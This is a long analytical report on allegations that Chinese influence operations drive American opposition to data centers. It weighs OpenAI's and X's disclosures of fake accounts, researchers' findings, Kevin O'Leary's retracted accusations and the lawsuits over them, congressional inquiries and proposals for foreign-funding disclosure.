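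Nimmo now leads threat investigations at OpenAI. The company put Tech and Tariffs in Category One and gave no category for Data Center Bandwagon, but said neither had gained much authentic engagement. "We didn't see any signs that they succeeded," Nimmo told reporters, according to NPR.

Investigators look for breakout because counting likes can mislead. Renée DiResta points out in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that fake accounts often like and repost each other, and she cautions that evidence of a network's effort doesn't show it had an impact. In 2022, when she worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, her group examined six networks, three linked to China and three to Iran, that had targeted that year's midterm elections on Twitter. The networks had posted 705,864 tweets, and 84% of those got no likes. One tweet, however, had 31,303 engagements, so even a network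 whose posts nearly all fail can occasionally reach an audience.

OpenAI depends on data centers and would benefit if the public blamed China for the opposition to them, so its admission that the posts drew little attention is more believable. But OpenAI can see what people ask ChatGPT to write much better than it can see who reads the results on another company's platform. X was better placed to measure the audience.

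### X's announcement

On 27 August 2026, X said it had found a "bot farm" of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which were posting in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy". The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* reproduces most of the statement. The posts claimed that data centers were raising household electricity prices and straining the grid, and X did not call either claim false. Some posts included AI-generated cartoons of data center operators getting rich at the public's expense.

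X published a few sample posts but no list of accounts. It didn't explain how it had connected them to China or what the other 199,800 accounts were posting about. It also gave no view or engagement figures, which a platform should have for its own posts. DiResta wants to know whether the 200 accounts were a dedicated campaign or one theme in a much larger spam operation, which X's statement leaves unclear.

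Elon Musk owns X, and his AI businesses rely on data centers. X did not respond when Axios asked for comment. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told Business Insider that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centers came from a big technology company with a "vested interest" in building them. If X released the posts, as Twitter did in 2022, other researchers could check its claims about reach.

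Linvill checked some of it anyway. He searched for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag in X's screenshots, on a Clemson platform that keeps data from suspended accounts, and found 90 posts, all from January. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it, and at least 59 had no engagement. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he said.

That goes a little beyond his data, because people can read a post without liking it or replying, and the 59 accounts are fewer than a third of the 200. But an account with no following that lasts for two or three posts is very unlikely to influence anyone.

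Linvill also concluded that X had found the campaign OpenAI reported in June. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm posting anti-AI data center* notes that X's samples included illustrations from OpenAI's report. The two disclosures therefore can't count as separate campaigns. X's disclosure adds some confirmation if its staff examined the accounts independently, but X hasn't said whether they started from OpenAI's findings.

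The posts also came too late to have started the opposition, since more than half of voters were already against a local data center in December 2025. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott had frozen data center construction in August. The day after X's announcement, he told Fox News that China was trying to influence the debate but that his decision had come from listening to constituents: "None of that has anything to do with China." Few governors would admit to being influenced by Chinese bots, so his denial isn't conclusive, but nobody has produced evidence against it.

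### What outside monitors found

OpenAI and X each examined only their own service, so there could be a larger campaign elsewhere. The Free Beacon argues that if China is using X, it is probably also using TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Facebook. The work report on Facebook makes it plausible that China at least aims to do so.

By June 2026, Graphika, a social media analysis company, had been tracking opposition to data centers on Facebook, Bluesky, TikTok and other platforms for a year. Its analyst Dina Sadek told Wired that the company had "not yet seen evidence of organized or scaled influence operations" traceable to a foreign actor, with two exceptions. One was a network of accounts with AI-generated avatars, which commented on many social issues and mentioned American technology companies only occasionally. The other was a group of Facebook pages, often run from Bangladesh. Sadek said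 Americans were leading the conversation online.

Linvill's group at Clemson, the Media Forensics Hub, reached much the same view. "We haven't found much," Linvill told NPR in June. He said that China's social media bots weren't posting much about data centers.

Monitoring of this kind can miss small operations. Linvill, for example, seems to have found the January posts only after X published its screenshots. Researchers are less likely to miss a large operation, because they can see posts that reach millions of people. This reasoning is weaker for private groups and secretly paid Americans, since neither would look like a network of fake accounts.

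### The pages run from Bangladesh

The foreign-run pages with the largest known audience are Facebook pages like the ones in Alethea's study, and they apparently have no government ties. 404 Media's *AI grifters are making anti data center slop with AI* describes hundreds of similar pages about life in individual states. A common AI-generated picture shows a message that a farmer has supposedly mowed into a field, refusing to give up an inch of land. One commenter wrote that, according to Facebook, "every farmer in every state has done this." The details vary by state, with a lake in the Michigan version and a mention of bourbon and horses in the Kentucky one.

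Many of these pictures had thousands of likes and hundreds of shares. A page called "Indiana Life", run from Bangladesh, had 44,000 followers, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*.

The content fits Masley's view that the operators are after clicks, which bring in money from ads and links. A page for fans of Alabama's football team posted a story about a local mother and daughter who had refused $26 million for their farm. The story was mostly true, but it happened in Kentucky. Spammers have long used the same methods for pictures with no political content, though someone running a political campaign might also move a story to another state. Graphika thinks the pages it found may exist only "for monetization purposes". 404 Media couldn't identify the operators of the pages it saw, and only some people in this business are abroad.

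Thousands of people reacted to these pages, which may have convinced a few readers that farmers everywhere were protesting. But the operators were following American opinion, because data centers were worth posting about only once many Americans disliked them.

Pro-AI groups nevertheless gave "Indiana Life" to Axios as an example when they accused China-linked actors of stirring up opposition. Their other examples were X accounts based in South Asia, Africa and Poland. None of the accounts was in China, and the groups admitted they couldn't say how many posts came from China or its proxies. The Africa-based account's post about water problems near a Meta data center in Georgia was based on reporting in American outlets such as the *New York Times*.

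### The campaign against rare earth plants

Chinese-linked accounts have opposed American industrial projects before. In 2022, the cybersecurity firm Mandiant reported that a network known as Dragonbridge had criticized a rare earth processing plant that the Australian company Lynas planned to build in Texas. Rare earths are metals used in magnets and electronics, and China dominates the market for them. Some of the fake accounts posed as Texans and, as Masley recounts, claimed that such plants would cause radioactive contamination, cancer and birth defects.

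The operators followed the industry closely. Dragonbridge accounts also attacked USA Rare Earth's planned Oklahoma plant soon after the company announced it on 9 June 2022, according to Industrial Cyber's *Chinese hackers use Dragonbridge campaign to target rare earth mining companies*. They attacked Appia, a Canadian company, as well, when it had just announced a discovery in Saskatchewan.

The campaign called for protests in Texas but didn't produce any, so the accounts posted unrelated photos and pretended it had. *China Digital Campaign Used Social Media to Target Mining Firms* (Insurance Journal, 2022) reports that Lynas and Appia told Reuters they learned of the campaign from Mandiant. Mandiant could not attribute it to a specific actor. *Chinese influence operation aimed to protect Beijing’s stake in rare earth mining* (CyberScoop) reports that Mandiant thought the operators were getting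 better at choosing their audience but still got little engagement because of "poor execution". Many accounts were obvious fakes, with English-sounding names followed by random characters.

Mandiant warned at the time that similar operations might target other industries important to China. OpenAI also cites the precedent, but compares it to the false claims about ChatGPT users' data, which also targeted a particular company. The comparison with data centers is looser, because the fake accounts in Texas were trying to start a protest movement, while those in 2026 joined one that already had wide support. The 2026 accounts still attracted almost no attention.

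The precedent makes it more plausible that people in China would secretly oppose American data centers, but it also gives reason to doubt that they were good at it. Researchers can only assess the operations they find, so a better one could have gone undetected.

### How headlines described the findings

The evidence that the accounts had a foreign link is strong, and some provincial office abroad probably directed them, though OpenAI's published evidence doesn't prove that. Nobody has found that the accounts affected opinion, law or a project, but many headlines implied that they did. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) begins more cautiously than its headline, saying that the accounts "sought to stir up" opposition. The contrast is sharper in Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, whose first sentence says that roughly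 200 accounts had "quietly tried" to influence Americans. Axios had been more careful in June, when its *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) said near the top that the campaigns "don't appear to have been effective".

Other headlines went further than their sources on who was responsible or how many people saw the posts. *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes* (Nickel, Khorram and Wendler, 2026) named China in its headline, but the report it covered had pointed to a private contractor. The full headline of TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* added that the content had gone "to thousands of followers", although X had given no figures for reach. The Free Beacon mentioned the 200,000 accounts in its subheading and wrote that they could "manipulate" the debate, but X had said that only of the 200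 accounts.

*Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, classifies the harm as "realized, not just potential" and describes the bot farm as "actively posting". An AI system wrote at least part of the entry, which the OECD says doesn't represent its official views. The only posts about data centers that Linvill found were seven months old by then and came from accounts X had already suspended. X's announcement, which included some of the cartoons, had 3.2 million views when The Next Web covered it.

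## How companies, Congress and the administration used the allegation

Investors, lobbyists and officials had spent months blaming foreigners for the opposition to data centers before X's announcement about a bot farm in August. Most accused China or "dark money" in general. Kevin O'Leary, an investor known from the television show *Shark Tank*, accused two organizations and three people by name. He later said he had no evidence, and he now faces two defamation suits.

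### Kevin O'Leary's accusations in Utah

O'Leary is backing Stratos, a data center complex planned for Box Elder County, Utah, near the Great Salt Lake. The original plan covered 40,000 acres and could eventually have supported nine gigawatts of computing capacity. *Kevin O’Leary claimed opposition to his Utah data center was fueled by Chinese money* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a packed public meeting on 4 May where protesters shouted "Shame!" and "Cowards!" at the county commissioners. The commissioners left the room and voted virtually to let the project move forward.

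O'Leary then claimed that more than 90% of the protesters were paid and had come by bus, some from outside the state. Fortune (2026) noted that he gave no evidence and that the *Salt Lake Tribune*'s reporting disputed the claim. On 11 May he told Maria Bartiromo of Fox Business that China was the only adversary that would want to stop Americans from building their grid and computing capacity. He also named two Utah groups, and CP24's *Kevin O’Leary accuses data centre opponents of being funded by China* (2026) reported two days later that he had accused them of taking Chinese government money. BPI published its first report the following week.

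One of the groups, Alliance for a Better Utah, advocates progressive policies. The other, Elevate Strategies, is a consulting firm that works for Democratic candidates. O'Leary also named Gabrielle Finlayson, a senior partner at Elevate; Joshua Kanter, who founded the Alliance; and Taylor Knuth, who used to run it. He suggested that they were "proxies for the Chinese government", according to KSL NewsRadio's *‘Oops’: Utah senator, Fox News apologize for linking data center foes* (2026).

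As evidence, O'Leary said in a Fox interview that his staff had done "a deep dig into the IP addresses" after a spike in online misinformation and had found "two cells inside of Utah". He also cited tax filings that he said showed Singham's Shanghai-based connections funding the Alliance (Rogelberg, 2026, *From the Trump administration to Kevin O’Leary, there’s a new narrative*).

The claim about IP addresses is hard to believe. Instagram and X don't show account holders the IP addresses of people who comment on their posts, so it's unclear how O'Leary's staff could have obtained them. An IP address also wouldn't show who was paying the person using it. The Alliance's communications director, Elizabeth Hutchings, said O'Leary had also claimed evidence of "millions of dollars" from the Chinese Communist Party. NPR checked the Alliance's tax filings and found revenue of around $200,000 in 2024,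 about the same as in earlier years. Public tax filings generally leave out donors' names, so they can't rule out a small foreign gift, but millions of dollars would have shown up in the total.

Both groups denied the accusation. "We are certainly not a Chinese cell," Finlayson told NPR, adding that nobody paid Elevate to make content. The Alliance posted a mock fundraising video with a hammer and sickle.

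O'Leary scaled back the project despite the accusations. Stuart Adams, the Republican president of the Utah Senate and one of the project's biggest advocates, sent him a list of demands. O'Leary agreed to all of them on 4 June, according to the Utah Senate's *O’Leary Concedes to President Adams’ Demands* (2026). They included independent environmental reviews, water for the Great Salt Lake and a 75% cut in the effective project area. Some news stories reported that he had cut the project by half, and others by three quarters. Both are right in a sense, because the total footprint fell by half, to 20,000 acres, but only 10,000 of those acres are available for data centers and other infrastructure.

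Adams said Utahns' concerns were "valid", but he lost his primary later that month, as did two of the commissioners who had voted for the project. But Stratos has survived. In late July the *Salt Lake Tribune* quoted O'Leary as saying design work was "full steam ahead", while the state development authority that had approved the project was on "pause".

### The retraction and the lawsuits

In June O'Leary was still calling China's role in the backlash "an irrefutable fact". On 25 June he posted on Instagram that he had "no evidence" that China or its Communist Party funded the two groups or the three people. Bartiromo apologized on air the next day and said Fox knew of no evidence of Chinese funding, direction or coordination, according to the transcript in Media Matters' *Fox Business anchor Maria Bartiromo apologizes for guest Kevin O'Leary accusing opponents* (2026). Her correction was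 broader than O'Leary's, which dealt only with funding. He had also accused the groups of repackaging Chinese Communist Party content, and he didn't take that back.

Todd Weiler, a Republican state senator and lawyer, had already repeated the claim. On 6 June he posted that the Alliance was "being partially funded with Chinese money", relying on information from representatives of O'Leary's company, O'Leary Digital. He apologized on 29 June: "Oops. I was duped." In May, before Weiler's post, the company's chief executive, Paul Palandjian, had backed away from the China claim in messages to KSL. He instead raised suspicions about who was funding Utah's progressive groups and referred KSL to an anonymous website.

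O'Leary told FOX 13 News that he had received a legal demand letter before he posted his correction, but he wouldn't say who sent it. The plaintiffs' law firm says he corrected himself only after it sent him a legal demand. O'Leary also told the station that he still believes China is producing misinformation about data centers, and that the issue is "not Utah specific".

The Alliance, Elevate, Kanter and Finlayson sued O'Leary and Fox News in federal court on 15 July. They allege that O'Leary linked them to the Chinese Communist Party in at least ten media appearances between 11 May and 3 June, which cost them money and exposed them to threats. Kanter and Finlayson say they had almost nothing to do with the organized opposition. According to the complaint, Finlayson appeared in one video about the project and Kanter made no public statements. The Alliance was more involved and joined a lawsuit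 in June over the authority that approved Stratos.

Knuth filed a separate suit on 14 October. KSL's *Another Utahn sues Kevin O'Leary, Fox News over defamation claims* reports that he had left the Alliance in early April, a month before the first interview, and was looking for work when O'Leary named him. He says he then lost his job leads. He is seeking damages and an injunction against further disparaging statements.

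O'Leary's attorney called the first suit a "cash grab", and Fox says it corrected the record on every program where O'Leary made the claims. In September, O'Leary and Fox asked the court to dismiss that case, arguing that their statements were protected speech. O'Leary argued that no "reasonable viewer" took his claims of Chinese influence as fact (Banta, 2026). American defamation law generally requires a false statement of fact, so obvious exaggeration is protected.

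The defense seems awkward for someone who said "There's no question about it" and claimed to have investigated. Weiler accepted the claim as fact, though he got it at least partly from O'Leary's company and may not have seen the broadcasts. The court had not ruled by mid-October, and no later ruling is publicly known.

If the cases go ahead, each side could demand the other's records. O'Leary's attorney says he welcomes this because it would expose the groups' "operations, funding, and coordination". O'Leary would also have to produce whatever his staff found. But the suits are about a few people in Utah, so winning them wouldn't settle whether China has influenced opposition anywhere else.

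### Industry groups and investors

Other supporters of AI mostly avoided naming local opponents. On *All-In*, a podcast hosted by technology investors, the fund manager Gavin Baker said it was "starting to feel or seem like" there might be a campaign funded by the Chinese Communist Party.

Trade and advocacy groups took the claim to Congress. Chuck Flint of the Coalition for Affordability & Prosperity, which opposes data center regulation, asked the chairs of the congressional intelligence committees to investigate foreign interference. Taylor Budowich, a former Trump White House official who founded the pro-AI group Innovation Council Action, also called for "immediate congressional attention". Steve DelBianco, head of the technology trade association NetChoice, told Axios that anxiety about AI makes Americans "particularly susceptible to disinformation about data centers".

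"Disinformation" doesn't describe the groups' examples very well. One of the three X posts they gave Axios complained that billionaires were pouring money into AI while laying off workers, which is mostly an opinion. Another came from news coverage of water problems in Georgia. The third distorted a prediction by Larry Fink of the investment company BlackRock that Americans' savings would help finance data centers. The groups did show that foreigners were posting about the subject, but people abroad post about most American controversies.

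Tim Donaghy of Greenpeace USA replied that companies point to "outside agitators" whenever they want to avoid legitimate criticism. Elena Schlossberg, an activist in Northern Virginia, said she knew the opposition was organic because people across the country had asked her for help. Her experience is good evidence that many opponents are sincere, though they could still have seen foreign propaganda.

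Ben Green of the University of Michigan told Rogelberg that if China could change American opinion this much, it would probably use that power on other issues too. His objection is reasonable against the claim that China created the backlash, but less so against Lyman's claim that foreign actors are adding to it.

### The earlier inquiries in Congress

Republicans in Congress were investigating the Singham network before the Bitcoin Policy Institute (BPI) connected it to opposition to data centers. In September 2025 Jason Smith, the Missouri Republican who chairs the House Ways and Means Committee, called The People's Forum "a likely CCP-funded propaganda arm". On 9 February 2026 he asked Tricontinental for documents about its funding, and the next day his committee held a hearing on foreign influence in American nonprofits. In April he and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee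 on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the IRS to examine the tax-exempt groups in the network. They also sent inquiry letters to The People's Forum, BreakThrough News and Tricontinental. BPI's first report lists most of these steps.

Lyman cites these inquiries as support for his allegation, and members of Congress then cited his report when they called for new investigations. These citations can make both the allegation and the inquiries look better supported than they are. A committee's letter is evidence that its chairman is suspicious, but the suspicion may rest on the same public newspaper articles.

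After BPI's report came out, the requests began to mention data centers:

| Date in 2026 | From | To | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Brett Guthrie and two subcommittee chairs, House Energy and Commerce Committee | FBI director and the co-chairs of the president's science and technology council | A briefing by 18 June on foreign influence and the government's response |
| 10 June | Senator Tom Cotton | Acting attorney general | A full Justice Department investigation |
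| 21 July | Six House members, including Lance Gooden and Pat Fallon | Acting attorney general | A review of foreign funding, FARA registration, nonprofit structures and coordination between agencies |
| Reported 23 September | Jason Smith and John Moolenaar | Treasury secretary and the IRS | An investigation of China-linked nonprofit money behind data center opposition |
| Reported 3 December | Pat Fallon | Justice Department | An investigation of Chinese links to a campaign in Maryland |

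None of these requests is known to have led to a public finding, a charge or the loss of tax-exempt status. That could change, since investigations are slow and agencies rarely discuss ongoing ones.

### The Energy and Commerce letter

Guthrie and his colleagues cited BPI and Power the Future. In a letter quoted in Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op* (2026), they described investigations that found foreign adversaries "engaged in a coordinated effort" to slow American AI. Lyman had explicitly left open whether his three strands "formally coordinate". Portuondo (2026) notes in *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition* that neither report established direct coordination between a foreign government and a particular American campaign.

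Guthrie also said in a statement that Americans deserved to know who was "bankrolling the disinformation campaign", which assumes that there is one. The letter itself included a request for a briefing, which is a sensible way to find out because intelligence agencies may have information that BPI can't get. There is no public record that the briefing took place.

The choice of recipients was a little odd. One was David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council and a regular host of *All-In*, where Baker had aired the same suspicion. Another, FBI director Kash Patel, was a more obvious recipient, but the administration had cut back its work on foreign influence. Robert Weissman, co-president of the liberal-leaning advocacy group Public Citizen, told the Ways and Means Committee at the February hearing that Attorney General Pam Bondi had eliminated the Justice Department's foreign influence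 task force (*Written Testimony of Robert Weissman*, 2026). He added that the administration had closed key programs at the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security that monitored foreign disinformation.

Food & Water Watch, which organized the coalition letter, called the Republicans' claims "disingenuous attacks" tied to big technology companies. Its policy director, Jim Walsh, said people oppose data centers because of energy bills, water use and pollution. He didn't say who funds the group, one of the things Guthrie said he wanted to know.

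### How Cotton changed BPI's claims

Senator Cotton (2026), an Arkansas Republican, wrote to Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche six days later and sent a copy to the director of the CIA. Much of the letter closely follows BPI's first report, but several changes in wording make the allegation considerably stronger.

| Subject | BPI's first report | Cotton's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | Leaves open whether the strands "formally coordinate" | A network of foreign actors "led by the Chinese Communist Party" |
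| The $2 billion | Came from "foreign-tied charitable vehicles" | Came from charitable entities "tied to this campaign" |
| The source of Singham's money | Delhi police "charged" that China was the "ultimate paymaster"; the conclusion says "judicially identified" | "Various investigations have found" that China is the paymaster |

The $2 billion in Lyman's report is the total that six European-linked funders gave to American groups for all purposes, and most of it had nothing to do with data centers. Cotton says in his letter that the Chinese Communist Party leads a campaign, then ties the funders to "this campaign". Someone who read only the letter would reasonably conclude that charities in a Chinese operation had spent $2 billion, which neither BPI nor anyone else has shown.

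Cotton also made the "paymaster" accusation without mentioning India or the police, and he gave no source for it. His letter has only two footnotes, which cite BPI's report and the 2023 *New York Times* investigation, published before the Delhi police filed their charge sheet. He therefore seems to have taken the accusation from BPI.

Cotton repeated one of Lyman's caveats, that Americans have "valid concerns" about energy costs and natural resources. Nineteen days after his letter, news outlets reported the grand jury investigation of Singham's finances. No public evidence indicates that Cotton prompted the investigation.

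The July letter, published by Rep. Gooden's office (2026), is more cautiously worded. Its six signatories write that recent reporting "raises questions" and that foreign-linked groups "may be" shaping the debate. They ask whether organizations have complied with disclosure laws, but do not state that China pays for the opposition. However, most of their evidence comes from BPI's two reports, and they describe the second as uncovering a "nationwide influence campaign" led by PSL. They also cite OpenAI's report on the fake accounts without mentioning that OpenAI found little sign that the accounts had an audience.

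### Burgum and Trump

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum endorsed the theory at a Breitbart News event in May, saying the opposition was "not organic and local" and that "some of this is foreign-sourced dark money". He also said that "the people who used to fight on climate change have shifted", which is partly right, since climate groups did take up data centers. By June he was telling Fox Business that anywhere trying to build data centers was "getting bombarded with foreign-directed propaganda". That claim is much broader, because it alleges foreign direction rather than funding and applies to every place trying to build them. Rogelberg reported that Burgum offered no concrete evidence.

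President Trump was less concerned. On 4 June, the day of the Energy and Commerce letter, a reporter asked whether he was worried that China was funding a movement against data centers. "No, I'm not worried about it," he said, adding that "they do things to us, and we do things to them". He didn't deny that China might be involved. He had just held what he called "a great meeting" with the Chinese, which gave him a diplomatic reason to play the matter down.

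Flavio Hickel, a political scientist at Washington College, told Rogelberg that AI has divided Trump's usually loyal supporters and that blaming China could help politically. In a Gallup poll that Rogelberg cites, around 63% of Republicans opposed data center construction. An official who supports data centers would rather tell those voters that China has misled people than tell them they are wrong. Even so, Burgum may have sincerely believed the reports.

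### Lyman's testimony

Lyman testified on 15 September before the House Foreign Affairs Subcommittee on South and Central Asia, and the Bitcoin Policy Institute (2026) announced the testimony in a press release the next day. The hearing covered covert influence by several countries, including Russia, Iran and Cuba.

Lyman told the subcommittee that China had "launched complex bot networks and media campaigns" to turn Americans against AI and data centers, according to *China targets US AI buildout* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. He cited X's bot farm and repeated the figures from his second report, saying the Singham network's activities had contributed to delays or reductions in about $23.6 billion of proposed investment. PSL played only a supporting role in some of the campaigns against these projects, so "contributed to" is safer than the press release's claim that the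 organizing had stalled or blocked them.

He also warned against treating every opponent as part of a foreign campaign. He said that there is a foreign influence campaign, but that Americans also have "genuine concerns". The evidence for those concerns is stronger than the evidence for a foreign campaign, at least if "campaign" means one coordinated effort.

Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank that studies China, gave the subcommittee a more general account of how influence works. He said Beijing "cannot simply command" an American university, journalist or activist, and has to cultivate relationships. It can offer access to markets, officials, data or funding, and punish people with visa restrictions or legal costs. Johnson's account makes it plausible that Singham is under pressure without receiving orders. It doesn't explain why residents of Box Elder County would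 oppose a data center, because most of them want nothing from Beijing.

The subcommittee's chairman, Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, said he wanted to expose hidden funding and artificial amplification without restricting protected speech. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, the ranking Democrat, agreed that foreign influence deserved scrutiny but argued that Congress should also examine Trump's foreign business relationships and his administration's handling of advanced AI chip exports. Her argument didn't rebut Lyman's allegation, but it was a fair point about priorities. If the worry is that China will overtake the United States in AI, chip sales to China could matter more than a *China Daily* article.

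### The appeal to the IRS and Fallon's letter

Eight days after the hearing, Nomani and Mizell (2026) reported in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* that Smith and Moolenaar had gone to the IRS again, this time with a letter about data centers. The headline implies that opposition to data centers already existed. RedState writer Ben Smith (2026) reported in *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* that the letter also went to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for whom Lyman used to write speeches.

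The IRS can revoke a charity's tax exemption if the charity breaks the rules, for example by backing candidates. Neither taking foreign money nor opposing a data center is in itself a violation. Smith and Moolenaar would need evidence of something else, such as false statements about where money came from or went.

Three weeks before the appeal, a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026) had warned Bessent and the IRS against targeting left-leaning nonprofits for political reasons. It responded to a *New York Post* report that Treasury officials planned to revoke some groups' tax-exempt status and wanted much of the work done before the midterm elections. The groups named included the Open Society Foundations and the Southern Poverty Law Center. The letter also cited section 7217 of the tax code, which makes it a crime for senior executive branch officials to ask the IRS to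 audit a particular taxpayer. The ban doesn't apply to members of Congress such as Smith and Moolenaar, but it limits how political appointees can pass on their requests.

The IRS may struggle to act on it. Weissman told Smith's committee that the division overseeing tax-exempt groups had lost a quarter of its staff by May 2025.

Fallon, a Texas Republican who had signed the July letter, made his own request to the Justice Department in December. Zimmermann (2026), in *Rep. Pat Fallon asks DOJ to investigate CCP links to anti-data center campaign*, reported on 3 December that Fallon was concerned about a Chinese influence campaign against a $5 billion project in Maryland. The project appears to be the one at Landover Mall in Prince George's County, where PSL helped lead the opposition. Fallon chose the case where BPI has its best evidence of PSL's influence, and a claim about one place is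 easier to investigate than a claim about the whole country. Investigators would still have to trace a connection from PSL's local chapter to someone in China.

### BPI's recommendations

Lyman ends his first report with three proposals:

1. Congress should require public disclosure of foreign funding for nonprofits' policy advocacy, using rules modeled on FARA.
2. The Treasury and the FBI should act on the Singham network's failure to register under FARA.
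3. State and local officials deciding on data centers should make sure the public knows who funds the advocacy groups taking part.

The first proposal covers 501(c)(3) charities and 501(c)(4) groups, in the report and in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's press release. Including 501(c)(4) groups makes sense because some of the money Lyman complains about passed through them, and a law limited to charities would leave that money as hard to trace as before.

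The second assumes public reporting has already shown that the case meets FARA's legal test, which requires a foreign principal's request or control, not just agreement. It would be better to ask prosecutors to find out whether it does, as Cotton and the July signatories did.

The third is the broadest because it isn't limited to foreign money or to opponents. If applied evenly, it would cover groups that campaign for data centers, and BPI itself if it testified. O'Leary Digital has made a narrower demand, which would not cover the funding of organized support for data centers. Palandjian said in July that O'Leary "continues to call for transparency about the funding behind organized opposition to critical infrastructure".

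### The case for and against disclosure

Disclosure would help residents judge what they hear. Someone at a hearing may reasonably want to know that an antiwar group gets a quarter of its money from sources linked to a businessman in Shanghai, even if the group's claims about water are correct. Disclosure can also protect people from false accusations, as when NPR could refute the story about millions of Chinese dollars in Utah because the Alliance's revenue was already public.

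Public Citizen also wants more disclosure, although its politics are very different from BPI's. Weissman told Congress that FARA is a disclosure law and that the Justice Department should enforce it generally, "with no political targeting". Bondi had limited criminal FARA cases to conduct resembling espionage, while a September 2025 presidential memorandum directed investigators to look for FARA violations among groups it associated with domestic terrorism. Weissman objected to this combination because he fears it will subject the administration's opponents to scrutiny that most foreign agents escape.

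Weissman prefers the DISCLOSE Act, a bill that would make 501(c)(4) groups engaged in election activity name donors who give more than $10,000. It would have little effect on advocacy about data centers, because writing to Congress or speaking at a zoning hearing is usually not election activity. Weissman also suggested considering a narrower FARA that focuses on foreign governments, parties and their proxies. This would keep the law aimed at foreign direction, but it would probably exempt private donors such as Wyss and the Oak Foundation, whom BPI wants to cover.

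Civil liberties groups have long worried that donors will face retaliation if their names are known. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP to hand over its membership list, because exposed members had faced threats and lost jobs. In 2021 the Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state. The American Civil Liberties Union supported the challenge, even though a conservative foundation had brought it. These cases suggest that courts would look closely at a disclosure law that covered ordinary advocacy, though they don't rule out all disclosure laws.

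The Utah plaintiffs describe similar harms, including threats to their safety and Knuth's lost job prospects, after O'Leary accused them of foreign ties. He later said he couldn't prove those ties. A donor who read about their experience might hesitate to give to a local environmental group, especially if her name would become public.

Paperwork is another burden, because FARA requires agents to file detailed registrations and keep them up to date. A large lobbying firm can manage this more easily than a volunteer group. Suppose a Michigan lake association opposes a data center that would draw water from the lake, and a dozen of its 300 members are Canadians who own cottages there. A strict law might require the association to register and report each Canadian's $50 dues. A $10,000 minimum, like the one in the DISCLOSE Act, would exempt the association and still cover gifts on the scale of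 Singham's.

Congress would also have to define foreign money. Singham is an American citizen who lives in Shanghai, and Wyss is a Swiss citizen who lives in Wyoming. A rule based on citizenship would miss Singham, the donor with the closest known ties to China. A rule based on residence would miss Wyss, and it would also cover Americans abroad who donate to charities at home. Congress could use both tests, but much of the money reaches advocacy groups through American foundations and funds, so the law would also have to say when a grant from an American charity still counts as foreign.
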